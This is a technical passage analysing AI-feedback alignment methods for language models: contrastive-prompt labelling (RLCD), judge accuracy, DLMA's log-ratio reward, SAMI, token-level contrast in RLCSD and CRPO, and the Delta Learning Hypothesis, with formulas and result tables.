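The prompts' labels also help with hard pairs, which is less obvious. Take a pair whose responses differ in quality by $d$, in either direction. The probability density of the positive response being better by $d$ is proportional to $e^{-(d-\Delta)^2/4}$, and that of its being worse by $d$ is proportional to $e^{-(d+\Delta)^2/4}$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

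$$P(\text{prompt label right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta d}}$$

The judge's accuracy on the same pair is $\Phi(d/(s\sqrt{2}))$. Both the judge's accuracy and the prompts' accuracy approach 0.5 as $d$ shrinks, but the prompts' accuracy falls more slowly when the separation is large. The judge can use only the two responses, which look almost alike, while the prompts add information about which response was more likely to be good before anyone read either.

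Yang and colleagues simulated pairs that differ by at most 0.2. At a separation of 3, the prompts were right 57.4% of the time, and a judge with $s=1$ was right 52.8% of the time. The formulas give the same figures at $d = 0.1$, roughly the average difference among such pairs. For the closest pairs, the prompts beat the judge only if the separation exceeds $2/(s\sqrt{\pi})$. When $s=1$, this threshold is about 1.13, and at separations between 0.95 and 1.13 the prompts are more accurate than the judge overall but less accurate on the closest pairs.

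The advantage on close pairs matters little because few pairs are close. With a single prompt, about 112 pairs in every 1,000 differ by 0.2 or less, and the judge labels about 59 of them correctly and 53 incorrectly. At a separation of 3, only 12 in 1,000 are that close, and the prompts label 7 of them correctly and 5 incorrectly. The labels are more accurate, but a reward model is trained on far fewer examples of fine distinctions.

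### Measured accuracy and implied separation

A separation of 3 is much larger than anything the measurements suggest. Yang and colleagues checked RLCD's labels with the same human-trained reward model as RLAIF's. Inverting the formula for the prompts turns each RLCD figure into a separation:

| Training pairs | RLAIF label accuracy | RLCD label accuracy | Implied RLCD separation |
|---|---|---|---|
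| Harmlessness, 7B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

All four separations are below 0.95, so a judge with $s=1$ would have beaten the prompts in every case. The actual judges were worse than that. On helpfulness, the 30B judge, which was the best of them, corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.8, and the 7B judge to about 5.2. On harmlessness, no value of $s$ fits, because the judges scored below 0.5 and a judge with purely random errors can't.

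This mismatch also weakens Yang and colleagues' suggestion that their model can explain why RLCD did badly when the 7B judge relabelled its pairs. At a separation of 3, a judge with $s=1$ would label about 94% of those pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the prompts, and at separations below about 1.2 it would do better than the prompts. Random error of that size doesn't account for such a heavy loss, though a much noisier judge or a biased one could.

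### The effect of an imperfect yardstick

The reward model that served as the yardstick makes mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting bias for any evaluator that sorts items into correct and incorrect. Applied to labels, if $\theta$ is the true label accuracy, $q_1$ the probability that the yardstick confirms a correct label and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one, the expected measurement is

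$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If the yardstick is right 80% of the time in both cases, labels with a true accuracy of 0.90 appear to have an accuracy of 0.74, because random errors pull every measured accuracy towards 0.5. Correcting for this would raise the four RLCD accuracies to 0.57, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.90, and the separations to 0.24, 1.19, 0.61 and 1.81. It would also move the RLAIF harmlessness figures further below chance, to 0.40 and 0.43.

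Yang and colleagues describe their yardstick as imperfect but don't give its accuracy. On helpfulness, it can't have been much below 74%, because even perfect labels would match the yardstick only as often as it is right. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested other reward models in *Elephant in the Room*, using a cleaned version of the same human data that kept only pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same response in at least three of four attempts. Four models of about 7 billion parameters scored between 62% and 76% on harmlessness and between 25% and 80% on helpfulness. An assumed accuracy of 80% is therefore optimistic, unless contrasting pairs are easier to rank than human-labelled ones, which they may well be.

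The human labels set a further limit, because a yardstick of this kind measures what crowdworkers would choose, even where they would choose badly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced this data, compared the researchers' own labels with those of crowdworkers and a preference model on about 320 examples. The preference model agreed best with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict.

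The correction becomes less reliable as the yardstick becomes less accurate, because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. One percentage point of measurement error becomes 1.7 points when the yardstick is 80% accurate and 2.5 points when it is 70% accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can become much less accurate when the judge is poor, and that using the same calibration for two systems adds more risk when the judge isn't equally accurate on both.

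RLAIF's pairs are probably closer together than RLCD's, so the yardstick should be less accurate on them. If both methods had a true label accuracy of 0.75, and the yardstick were 80% accurate on RLCD's pairs but 70% accurate on RLAIF's, their measured accuracies would be 0.65 and 0.60. This effect could explain some of RLCD's measured lead, but not RLAIF's results below 0.5.

Some biases raise the figures for RLCD. Wrongly labelled pairs tend to be close together, which makes them harder for the yardstick to reject. If it confirmed 80% of correct labels but rejected only 60% of wrong ones, the corrected accuracy for 7B helpfulness would be 0.70 instead of 0.80. A shared preference for long answers would also inflate the result. If the positive prompt mainly makes responses longer, a yardstick that rewards length will confirm the label whether or not the response is better. In *A Long Way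 to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length after training on human comparisons of answers to questions, and 0.67 after training on RLCD's helpfulness pairs.

The choice of judge can affect the estimate more than any of these corrections. GPT-4 agreed with 75.5% of the labels that Wang and colleagues got from positive and negative tags, but PairRM, a reward model that compares responses side by side, agreed with only 56.5%. The implied separation is 0.98 using GPT-4 and 0.23 using PairRM. Both judges agreed with more of the labels when the model first described a good or bad answer, and PairRM's agreement was then 85.5%. Measured label accuracies therefore seem more useful for ranking ways of prompting than for estimating the separation.

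### When the assumptions fail

The formulas treat quality as a single number, but RLCD's harmlessness tags often mention helpfulness too. Suppose the positive prompt raises harmlessness by 2 units relative to the negative prompt but lowers helpfulness by 1, and the two qualities vary independently. The label then correctly identifies the less harmful response 92% of the time, but for a developer who values both qualities equally, it identifies the better response overall only 69% of the time.

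The assumption of equal spread is less of a problem. Yang and colleagues note that the exact shape of the distribution isn't critical, provided it has a single peak. If the two spreads differ, the accuracy becomes $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2})$, where $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations for the positive and negative prompts. A negative prompt may produce more varied responses, since there are many ways to answer badly. Doubling its standard deviation at a separation of 3 lowers the accuracy from 98% to 91% overall, and from 57% to 53% on pairs that differ by about 0.1. The labels are still good, but they lose most of their advantage on close pairs.

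A more serious failure occurs when the prompts shift quality on only some requests. A model might ignore the negative tag, misread it, or have no obvious way to be harmful when the user asks about nachos. If the prompts have no effect on 30% of requests and separate the outputs by 3 on the rest, overall accuracy is still 84%. But most of the close pairs then come from requests where the prompts had no effect, so accuracy on pairs within 0.2 of each other falls to about 51.5%, below the judge's 52.8%.

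The same average accuracy can come from different patterns of separation across requests. The 0.74 for helpfulness at 30B is equally consistent with a separation of 0.91 on every request and with a separation of 3 on half the requests and none on the other half. In the second case, the labels are nearly all correct for half the requests and random for the rest, and a developer would gain more from finding and removing the requests on which the prompts have no effect than from rewording the prompts. Measuring accuracy separately for different kinds of request would help to distinguish the two cases, but Yang and colleagues report only the overall figure for each task.

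### Accurate labels or informative pairs

More extreme prompts make the labels more accurate, but Yang and colleagues argue against pushing the outputs as far apart as possible. A classifier usually learns most from examples near the boundary between its categories, and a reward model learns little from very different responses that it can already distinguish. RLCD gives up some of the close examples to get more accurate labels, which is a good trade when the judge is weak.

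Yang and colleagues advise using gentler prompts with larger models for the same reason. They expect a larger model's responses to vary less in quality, and the model to make smaller errors as a judge. Separation is measured relative to the spread of responses, so halving the spread doubles the separation even if the prompts shift the average by the same amount. Increasing separation from 1.5 to 3 raises label accuracy from 86% to 98%, but cuts the share of pairs within 0.2 of each other from about 6% to about 1%. Weaker wording would reduce the separation again. Yang and colleagues also mention PREADD, which adjusts how strongly a prompt influences the text, as a way to do this without rewriting the tags.

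They didn't test the advice to use weaker wording, and their measurements only partly support it. Label accuracy rose from 7B to 30B on both tasks, as it would if the separation grew. But 26% of the 30B helpfulness labels and 40% of the harmlessness labels still counted as wrong, so the pairs don't look trivially easy. Even corrected for a yardstick that is 80% accurate, the harmlessness separation is only 0.61, and gentler prompts would probably make those labels worse. The case for weaker wording is stronger on helpfulness, where the corrected separation is 1.81.

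With a sufficiently accurate judge, a developer can keep the close pairs and leave out the negative prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest making the responses more alike in that situation. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that relies on the judge, though it tries to make the responses more varied. To compare two lists of principles derived from human feedback, they trained a version of Mistral-7B on each. After a first round of fine-tuning on revised answers, each model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. It wrote one at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and the other at 0.9; a higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then chose the response that better followed a randomly selected principle, and the researchers used DPO to train the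 model on these choices.

Changing the temperature mostly affects how much responses vary, not how good they are on average, so it doesn't show which response in a pair is better. It can still help the judge a little by making close pairs rarer. If the higher temperature raised the standard deviation of quality from 1 to 1.5, the accuracy of a judge with $s=0.5$ would rise from 85% to 88%. Contrasting prompts would need a separation of about 1.7 to match that, which is larger than three of the four corrected values for RLCD.

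It is unknown whether GPT-4.1-mini is that accurate on these requests. It failed to choose in 24 cases for one list of principles and 26 for the other, leaving 3,976 and 3,974 pairs. This undecided rate of about 0.6% doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that always picked the first response would never be undecided. Bell and colleagues report no check of the judge's choices against human labels, and they don't mention shuffling the order of the two responses. If the response sampled at temperature 0.6 always came first, a preference for either position would also have favoured one temperature.

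The trained models differed in the direction the principles would suggest. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model trained on the list with more emphasis on ethics and safety, and in 37% of those from the other model. The earlier fine-tuning also used the two lists, so the difference can't show how accurate the judge's labels were.

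## Scoring a response by its probability under both prompts

Aiwei Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Apple introduced Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA) in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. They generate each pair of responses with a positive and a negative prompt, as in RLCD, then have the same model compute how probable each response is under each prompt. DLMA therefore uses both what the model wrote, which labels based only on the prompts don't reflect, and which prompt each response came from, which a judge doesn't consider.

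### From probabilities to a training signal

A language model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it. It can do this for a finished response as easily as for one it is still writing, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the response's log-probability. A long response has a low log-probability simply because it contains many tokens, so the number means little on its own. DLMA compares two log-probabilities of the same response. The log-ratio score of a response $y$ to a request $x$ is

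$$s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid p_+, x) - \log \pi(y \mid p_-, x)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the positive and negative instructions. A response with a score of 3 is about 20 times as probable under the positive prompt as under the negative one. DLMA then scores the pair by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's:

$$R = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

Two pairs with invented log-probabilities show how this works. The second is based on the RLCD pair about nachos, where the helpful tag produced a useless question and the unhelpful tag produced a usable answer.

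| Response | Log-probability, positive prompt | Log-probability, negative prompt | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen | −42 | −55 | 13 |
| Pair 1, rejected | −60 | −48 | −12 |
| Pair 2, chosen | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| Pair 2, rejected | −31 | −34 | 3 |

In the first pair, $R$ is 25. Each response fits the prompt that produced it much better than the other prompt, so the label is probably right. In the second pair, $R$ is −5, because the useless question is slightly more typical of the negative prompt and the usable answer is slightly more typical of the positive one. The useless question has the higher log-probability under both prompts only because it is short, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

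DLMA trains on the pairs with a modified DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta_1\,\mathrm{clamp}(R, -40, 40)\right)\right]$$

Plain DPO only trains the model to favour the chosen response, and the new last term makes the target margin grow with $R$. The clamp limits values to between −40 and 40 so that a few extreme pairs can't dominate. Aiwei Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\beta_1$ to 0.2.

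Plain DPO starts every pair with an update weight of 0.5, whereas DLMA starts the first invented pair with a weight of $\sigma(0.2 \times 25)$, or about 0.99. That weight falls to 0.5 only after training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 50, when plain DPO would have almost stopped updating on the pair.

The second pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27, roughly half what it would be in plain DPO. The update still makes the useless question more probable, which is the wrong direction, because the loss never reverses a label. A negative $R$ only weakens the update. At $R = -40$, the weight is about 0.0003, which effectively deletes the pair.

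A developer can also use the score to find requests on which the prompts have no effect, which make average label accuracy hard to interpret. If the model ignores the instructions, a response has about the same probability under both prompts, so $R$ is close to zero. DLMA gives such pairs the ordinary DPO weight, but a developer could discard them based on $R$ instead.

### The assumption behind the score

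A high log-ratio score means that a response is typical of the positive prompt, which isn't the same as being good. Aiwei Liu and colleagues connect the two with an assumption about single tokens. Suppose the model has written part of a response, $y_{<t}$, and adds the token $y_t$. They assume that some pair of prompts exists for which the probability that the token improved the response equals the probability that the positive prompt wins a comparison for that token:

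$$\frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\le t})}}{e^{r(x,\,y_{\le t})} + e^{r(x,\,y_{<t})}} = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid p_+, x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid p_+, x, y_{<t}) + \pi(y_t \mid p_-, x, y_{<t})}$$

The left side applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the response with and without its newest token. In the paper's example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is". The word "good", which would endorse the hatred, is more probable under the negative prompt, while "not" is more probable under the positive one.

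If the two sides are equal, each token's log-ratio equals the reward that token adds, $r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$. Summing over the whole response leaves only the reward of the full response minus the reward of an empty one. The empty response's reward is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels, and $R$ equals $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, the reward gap that a reward model would have to learn from data.

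The researchers concede that the assumption may be strong. It requires every difference between a response's probabilities under the two prompts to come from the attribute the developer wants to teach. If the positive prompt also makes the model more formal, formal wording raises the score even if the response is no less harmful.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see the problem. For someone who knows that one of the two prompts produced a response, and initially considers them equally likely, $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the positive prompt. The score therefore measures how recognisable the prompt is in the text. When each response comes from its own prompt, the average of $R$ is

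$$\mathbb{E}[R] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_-\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_- \,\|\, \pi_+\big]$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the model's distributions over responses under the two prompts. Neither divergence can be negative. Prompts that changed nothing but the spelling would still give most pairs a positive $R$, so a positive value on a freshly generated pair is only weak evidence that the label is right.

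### Agreement with GPT-4 and with people

Aiwei Liu and colleagues tested the score on Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B after fine-tuning both to follow instructions. They used tags in the style of RLCD, such as "(law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response)" and "(illegal, unethical, toxic response)". On requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions with human preference labels, they compared the sign of $R$ with GPT-4's preference. They also had Llama models judge the same pairs in the ordinary way, as "text judges". The table shows how often each method agreed with GPT-4.

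| Method | Self-generated pairs | Pairs already in PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio score, Llama2-7B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Log-ratio score, Llama2-13B | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Text judge, Llama2-7B | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Text judge, Llama2-13B | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Text judge, Llama2-70B | 64.9% | 64.8% |

On self-generated pairs, the 7B model's probabilities were a much better guide than its stated verdicts, and better than the verdicts of a model ten times its size. The result was similar on 1,000 of these pairs labeled by humans, where the 7B score matched the human labels 79.4% of the time and the 7B text judge matched them 56.8% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 87.4% of the time, so a strong text judge already beat the score at the time, and the result mainly applies to models that are too weak to judge.

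The comparison also leaves out how often GPT-4 agreed with the prompts' own labels. Most self-generated pairs had a positive $R$, so the score and the prompts gave them the same label. Much of the 77.4% could therefore come from knowing which prompt produced each response, which the text judge wasn't told.

Two further results suggest that the score adds information beyond which prompt produced each response. On the PKU-SafeRLHF requests, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in 35% of pairs with an $R$ between 0 and 10, but in 80% of pairs with an $R$ above 30. (GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10, so some of the other 65% may be ties.) The researchers also generated pairs in which both responses came from the same prompt, and GPT-4's preference still rose with the score.

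### Why the score fails on other text

For the pairs already in PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4's preference was about the same at every value of the score. Aiwei Liu and colleagues use their assumption to explain this. Responses from one model tend to resemble each other in vocabulary, format and tone, so the attribute named in the prompts accounts for much of the difference between them. Responses from elsewhere differ in many other ways that can also change the ratio.

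The Bayesian reading leads to the same conclusion, because it assumes that the model wrote the response under one of the two prompts. If someone else wrote it, the score compares two poor fits. Suppose that features unrelated to harm shift each token's log-ratio by about 0.5 in a random direction. Over 200 tokens, these shifts would typically add up to about 7 in either direction, enough to hide a real difference of 3 or 4.

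The score seems to work whether the model wrote the text under the positive prompt, the negative prompt or a single shared one, since it also worked on pairs from the same prompt. But it is limited to text from the model itself, so a developer can use it to check newly generated pairs but can't expect it to clean a dataset that people or other models wrote.

### Training with the score

To measure what each part of DLMA contributes, Aiwei Liu and colleagues trained several variants of Llama2-7B and had GPT-4 compare their responses to 2,000 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF.

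| DLMA against | DLMA wins | DLMA loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Context distillation | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| RLCD | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| DLMA, both responses from one prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| DLMA with PPO instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| DLMA without the score | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| DPO on human labels | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| RLHF on human labels | 40% | 38% | 22% |
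| Llama2-7B given the positive prompt | 47% | 18% | 35% |

Contrasting prompts mattered more than the score. The full method's wins exceeded its losses by 29 percentage points against a version without contrasting prompts, and by 13 points against a version that lacked only the score. Two responses to the same prompt differ less, so there is less for the score to weigh.

Switching from PPO to DPO added 27 points, about twice as much as using the score did. Much of DLMA's 18-point lead over RLCD may come from the training algorithm, since RLCD used PPO. The researchers note that the score suits DPO better because it compares two responses, while PPO needs a separate reward for each response.

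The last row of the table shows an advantage over context distillation, which can at best reproduce the behaviour of the prompted model. DLMA's chosen responses came from that same prompted model, yet GPT-4 preferred the trained model, run without the prompt, to the prompted one. Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses took the model further in the desired direction than the chosen responses went.

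The claim that DLMA surpasses RLHF with human labels has weaker support. Its lead of 40% to 38% on 2,000 requests is about one standard error, so the two methods were effectively tied. Results on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data resembled those on PKU-SafeRLHF. DLMA also improved Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B by similar amounts, but the researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

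### Training each response to fit its own principle

DLMA uses the log-ratio score to weigh pairs and treats one response in each pair as bad. SAMI, introduced in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), instead trains the model to increase the score itself and treats every response as a good answer to some instruction. A language model first writes a list of principles and an opposite for each. A constitution combines one version of each principle. For example, one constitution might ask for a concise, comprehensive summary, and another for a wordy, comprehensive one.

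The model in training answers each request under two constitutions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, producing $y_1$ and $y_2$. SAMI then computes the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions, the same four numbers that DLMA needs for a pair. The training objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and responses, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. For $C$ constitutions, it is

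$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction is large when a constitution makes its own response more probable than the other responses. The second is large when a response is more probable under its own constitution than under the others. With two constitutions, the second fraction becomes $2\sigma(s(y_1))$ for the first response and $2\sigma(-s(y_2))$ for the second, where $s$ is the log-ratio score with $c_1$ as the positive prompt and $c_2$ as the negative one. SAMI therefore raises the score of the response to $c_1$ and lowers that of the response to $c_2$.

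SAMI and DLMA weight easy pairs in opposite ways. In the first invented pair, each response is already far more probable under its own prompt, so SAMI's objective is almost at its maximum and the pair has almost no influence. SAMI learns mostly from responses that the model doesn't yet clearly associate with their instructions. DLMA gives the same pair nearly the highest possible weight and relies on pairs whose labels seem most likely to be correct.

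RLCD and DLMA make a model less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contains no instruction, whereas SAMI makes it better at following whichever principles the prompt contains. A developer therefore still has to include the constitution when using a model trained with SAMI. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that SAMI could also help train models to follow harmful principles, and they withheld the responses from their dialogue experiment because some of their constitutions encouraged harmful content.

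For that experiment, they trained Mistral-7B with principles written by Claude Opus, and GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed a constitution asking for helpfulness and harmlessness. After three rounds, the trained model's length-corrected win rate against the original was 66% on helpfulness requests and 77% on harmlessness requests. Each round restarted from the original model, using responses from the previous round's model. The final version was trained for only six gradient steps from the original, on 768 examples, so the training probably strengthened an existing link between principles and behaviour.

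SAMI won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness against Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had gone through ordinary instruction training. Each test used 250 requests, so the standard error is about three points and the helpfulness result is compatible with a tie.

For summaries of Reddit posts, it made little difference which model wrote the principles. Mistral-7B beat its original version 71% of the time with principles from the small Mistral-7B-Instruct and 70% with principles from Claude Opus. Fränken and colleagues then trained Llama3-70B on fifteen varied principles, such as writing like a pirate, and tested it on five new ones. It beat the original model in 60% of comparisons on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. This is the best evidence that SAMI teaches a general connection between instructions and responses, because a model that had only learned fifteen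 styles wouldn't have improved on the other five.

SAMI needs the model's responses to depend on the constitution, at least weakly, before training starts. If a model writes the same thing under both constitutions, matching responses to constitutions teaches it nothing useful. Too much training can make the model forget earlier abilities and write gibberish, because the objective rewards text that is easy to match to its constitution and doesn't directly reward quality. Fränken and colleagues limit this problem by training for very few steps. They also report a bias towards longer responses, which they reduced for summaries by asking for concise ones.

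*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), a small follow-up, suggests that the starting model matters. The researchers first tried to generate the data with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model they were training, but switched to its stronger Instruct version. When GPT-4 judged how well responses followed a constitution, SAMI beat DPO 57.5% of the time and ordinary fine-tuning 58.15% of the time. The lead is modest, and because a stronger model wrote the data, the result doesn't show that the base model could have improved by training on its own responses.

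### Contrasts at every token

By 2026, researchers were applying the same subtraction to individual tokens during reinforcement learning. They were training models to succeed at tasks such as mathematics and web search rather than to follow principles, but checkable answers make it easier to see when the difference has the wrong sign.

Aiwei Liu and Lijie Wen, who worked on DLMA, also worked on *RLCSD* with Pan and colleagues. *RLCSD* starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each final answer. GRPO rewards or penalises every token of an attempt equally, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long and a single mistake made its answer wrong.

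For more detail, one can show the same model a correct solution as a hint and measure how the probability of each token in its own attempt changes. Pan and colleagues found that such a hint mostly changed the style. On mathematical problems, the average change in log-probability was 0.263 for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", compared with 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. The model became more direct once it had seen a solution, and training on this signal shortened its reasoning.

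Their remedy is to compute the probabilities a second time with a wrong solution as the hint and subtract:

$$e_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h_+, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h_-, y_{<t})$$

This is one token's contribution to the log-ratio score, with a correct hint $h_+$ and an incorrect hint $h_-$ in place of the two instructions. Both hints use the same template, and even the incorrect one is labeled "Correct final answer". The effect of having seen any solution is therefore similar in both terms and largely cancels, so the score depends more on the mathematics. RLCD's rule that the two prompts should have similar wording serves the same purpose.

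The wrong hints come from the model's own failed attempts, so a single hint may contain a different error from the attempt under review. The 51% rate of wrong signs for single hints is a worst case, because Pan and colleagues had a language model choose the least similar hint for each incorrect attempt. They brought the rate below 8% by averaging over random hints, so part of the improvement comes from no longer choosing the worst hint. The effect on trained models is a fairer measure of what averaging adds.

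The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on three mathematics competitions and on logic puzzles about who is lying.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| GRPO with a correct hint only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| GRPO with a correct hint and one wrong hint | 76.8 | 64.4 |
| RLCSD (a correct hint and four wrong hints) | 78.4 | 68.2 |
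| RLCSD with the contrast also setting the direction | 75.7 | 62.4 |

Using only the correct hint gave worse results than GRPO without hints. Adding one wrong hint brought the mathematics results most of the way back to GRPO's level and the puzzle results above it, and adding four clearly beat GRPO on both. With other models, the advantage over GRPO in mathematics was smaller, at 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.1 for Olmo-3-7B, but the gains on logic puzzles were still 3.3 and 4.9 points.

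In the last row, Pan and colleagues used the contrast as the reward for each token. In RLCSD, the answer checker normally determines whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, and the contrast only changes the size of the update on the 20% to 30% of tokens where the signal is strongest. DLMA has a similar safeguard, because the prompts determine which response training favours and the score affects only how strongly it is favoured. The large drop in the last row suggests that even an averaged contrast is too unreliable to determine the direction of an update by itself.

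*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses contrast differently. Its method, CRPO, trains agents that search the web over many steps. The teacher, a copy of the model, is given a successful attempt at the same task, while the student is not. Neither is given a wrong hint. CRPO sorts positions in the student's text into "positive" and "negative" by how much more certain the teacher is than the student about the next token.

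Wu and colleagues take a sudden gain in certainty as a sign that the teacher is copying the successful attempt instead of reasoning. This happened mostly just after a search result. Between 10 and 30 tokens after one, the teacher was markedly more certain than the student at 72% to 76% of positions, compared with 14% beyond 50 tokens. CRPO treats the 30% of positions with the smallest gain in certainty as positive ($P$) and the rest as negative ($N$). If $D_t$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between student and teacher at position $t$, the loss is

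$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{t \in P} e^{-D_t}}{\sum_{t \in P \cup N} e^{-D_t}}$$

Lowering the loss makes the student more like the teacher at the positive positions and less like it at the negative ones. SAMI's objective has the same general form, with matched responses and constitutions in the numerator.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the negative half of the loss is necessary. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to imitate the teacher at the positive positions and ignore the rest, and another with the full loss. The full loss scored higher on all four of their search benchmarks, by 3.9 points on GAIA, 4.0 on WebWalkerQA, 1.4 on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. These differences are small. If xbench-DeepSearch has 100 questions, as the whole-number scores suggest, 4.0 points is four more correct answers. Gains on all four benchmarks make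 chance a less likely explanation, but they show only that pushing the model away from some of the teacher's predictions helped a search agent find answers.

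## Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one instead of using a negative prompt

RLCD and DLMA get the worse response in each pair by prompting a model to answer badly. A developer can instead send the ordinary request to a weaker model, whose response is usually worse than the stronger model's. The developer still labels the responses by how they were produced, so this method doesn't need a judge either.

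*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta"), even when neither is better than what the model already writes. Under this hypothesis, imitating the chosen response would not help the model and might harm it, but preference training on the pair would raise the model's quality above that of the chosen response.

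They first noticed the effect in UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from many models with scores from GPT-4. They removed every response from a model that ranked close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which trains the model to imitate them, lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses instead raised the average to 64.5.

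### Two controlled experiments

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write answers with an exact number of bold sections and kept only those that complied. As in contrastive prompting, both responses in a pair came from one model under two instructions, but here each response was checked against its instruction. Geng and colleagues then trained the same model on these answers and counted the sections it wrote for new requests.

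| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number it wrote towards three. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81, and some answers had almost every word in bold. The model learned from the pairs to write more sections, but not when to stop, so pairs that differ in style could lead a model to exaggerate that style too. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, so DPO alone did not cause the increase.

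The second experiment targeted general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 requests, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. This raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Instead, supervised training on its own answers lowered the average from 63.9 to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

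A gain of 0.4 points is small, though seven of the eight benchmarks improved. The 1.1-point difference between the two label orders is better evidence that the direction of the preference mattered. The chosen answers were the model's own, so it had nothing to learn by imitating them, and any gain came from the comparison with the 3B model's answers.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

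Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier with a straight boundary. The student $\theta_0$, the two teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, and the ideal classifier $\theta^*$ are each a direction in space. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the ideal one. The cosines of these angles for the student and the two teachers are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, so a higher $\alpha$ means a more accurate classifier.

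Training moves the student towards the labels of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. With all directions scaled to length one, the average update is proportional to $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of that difference along the ideal direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however poor both teachers are. The student starts to improve if

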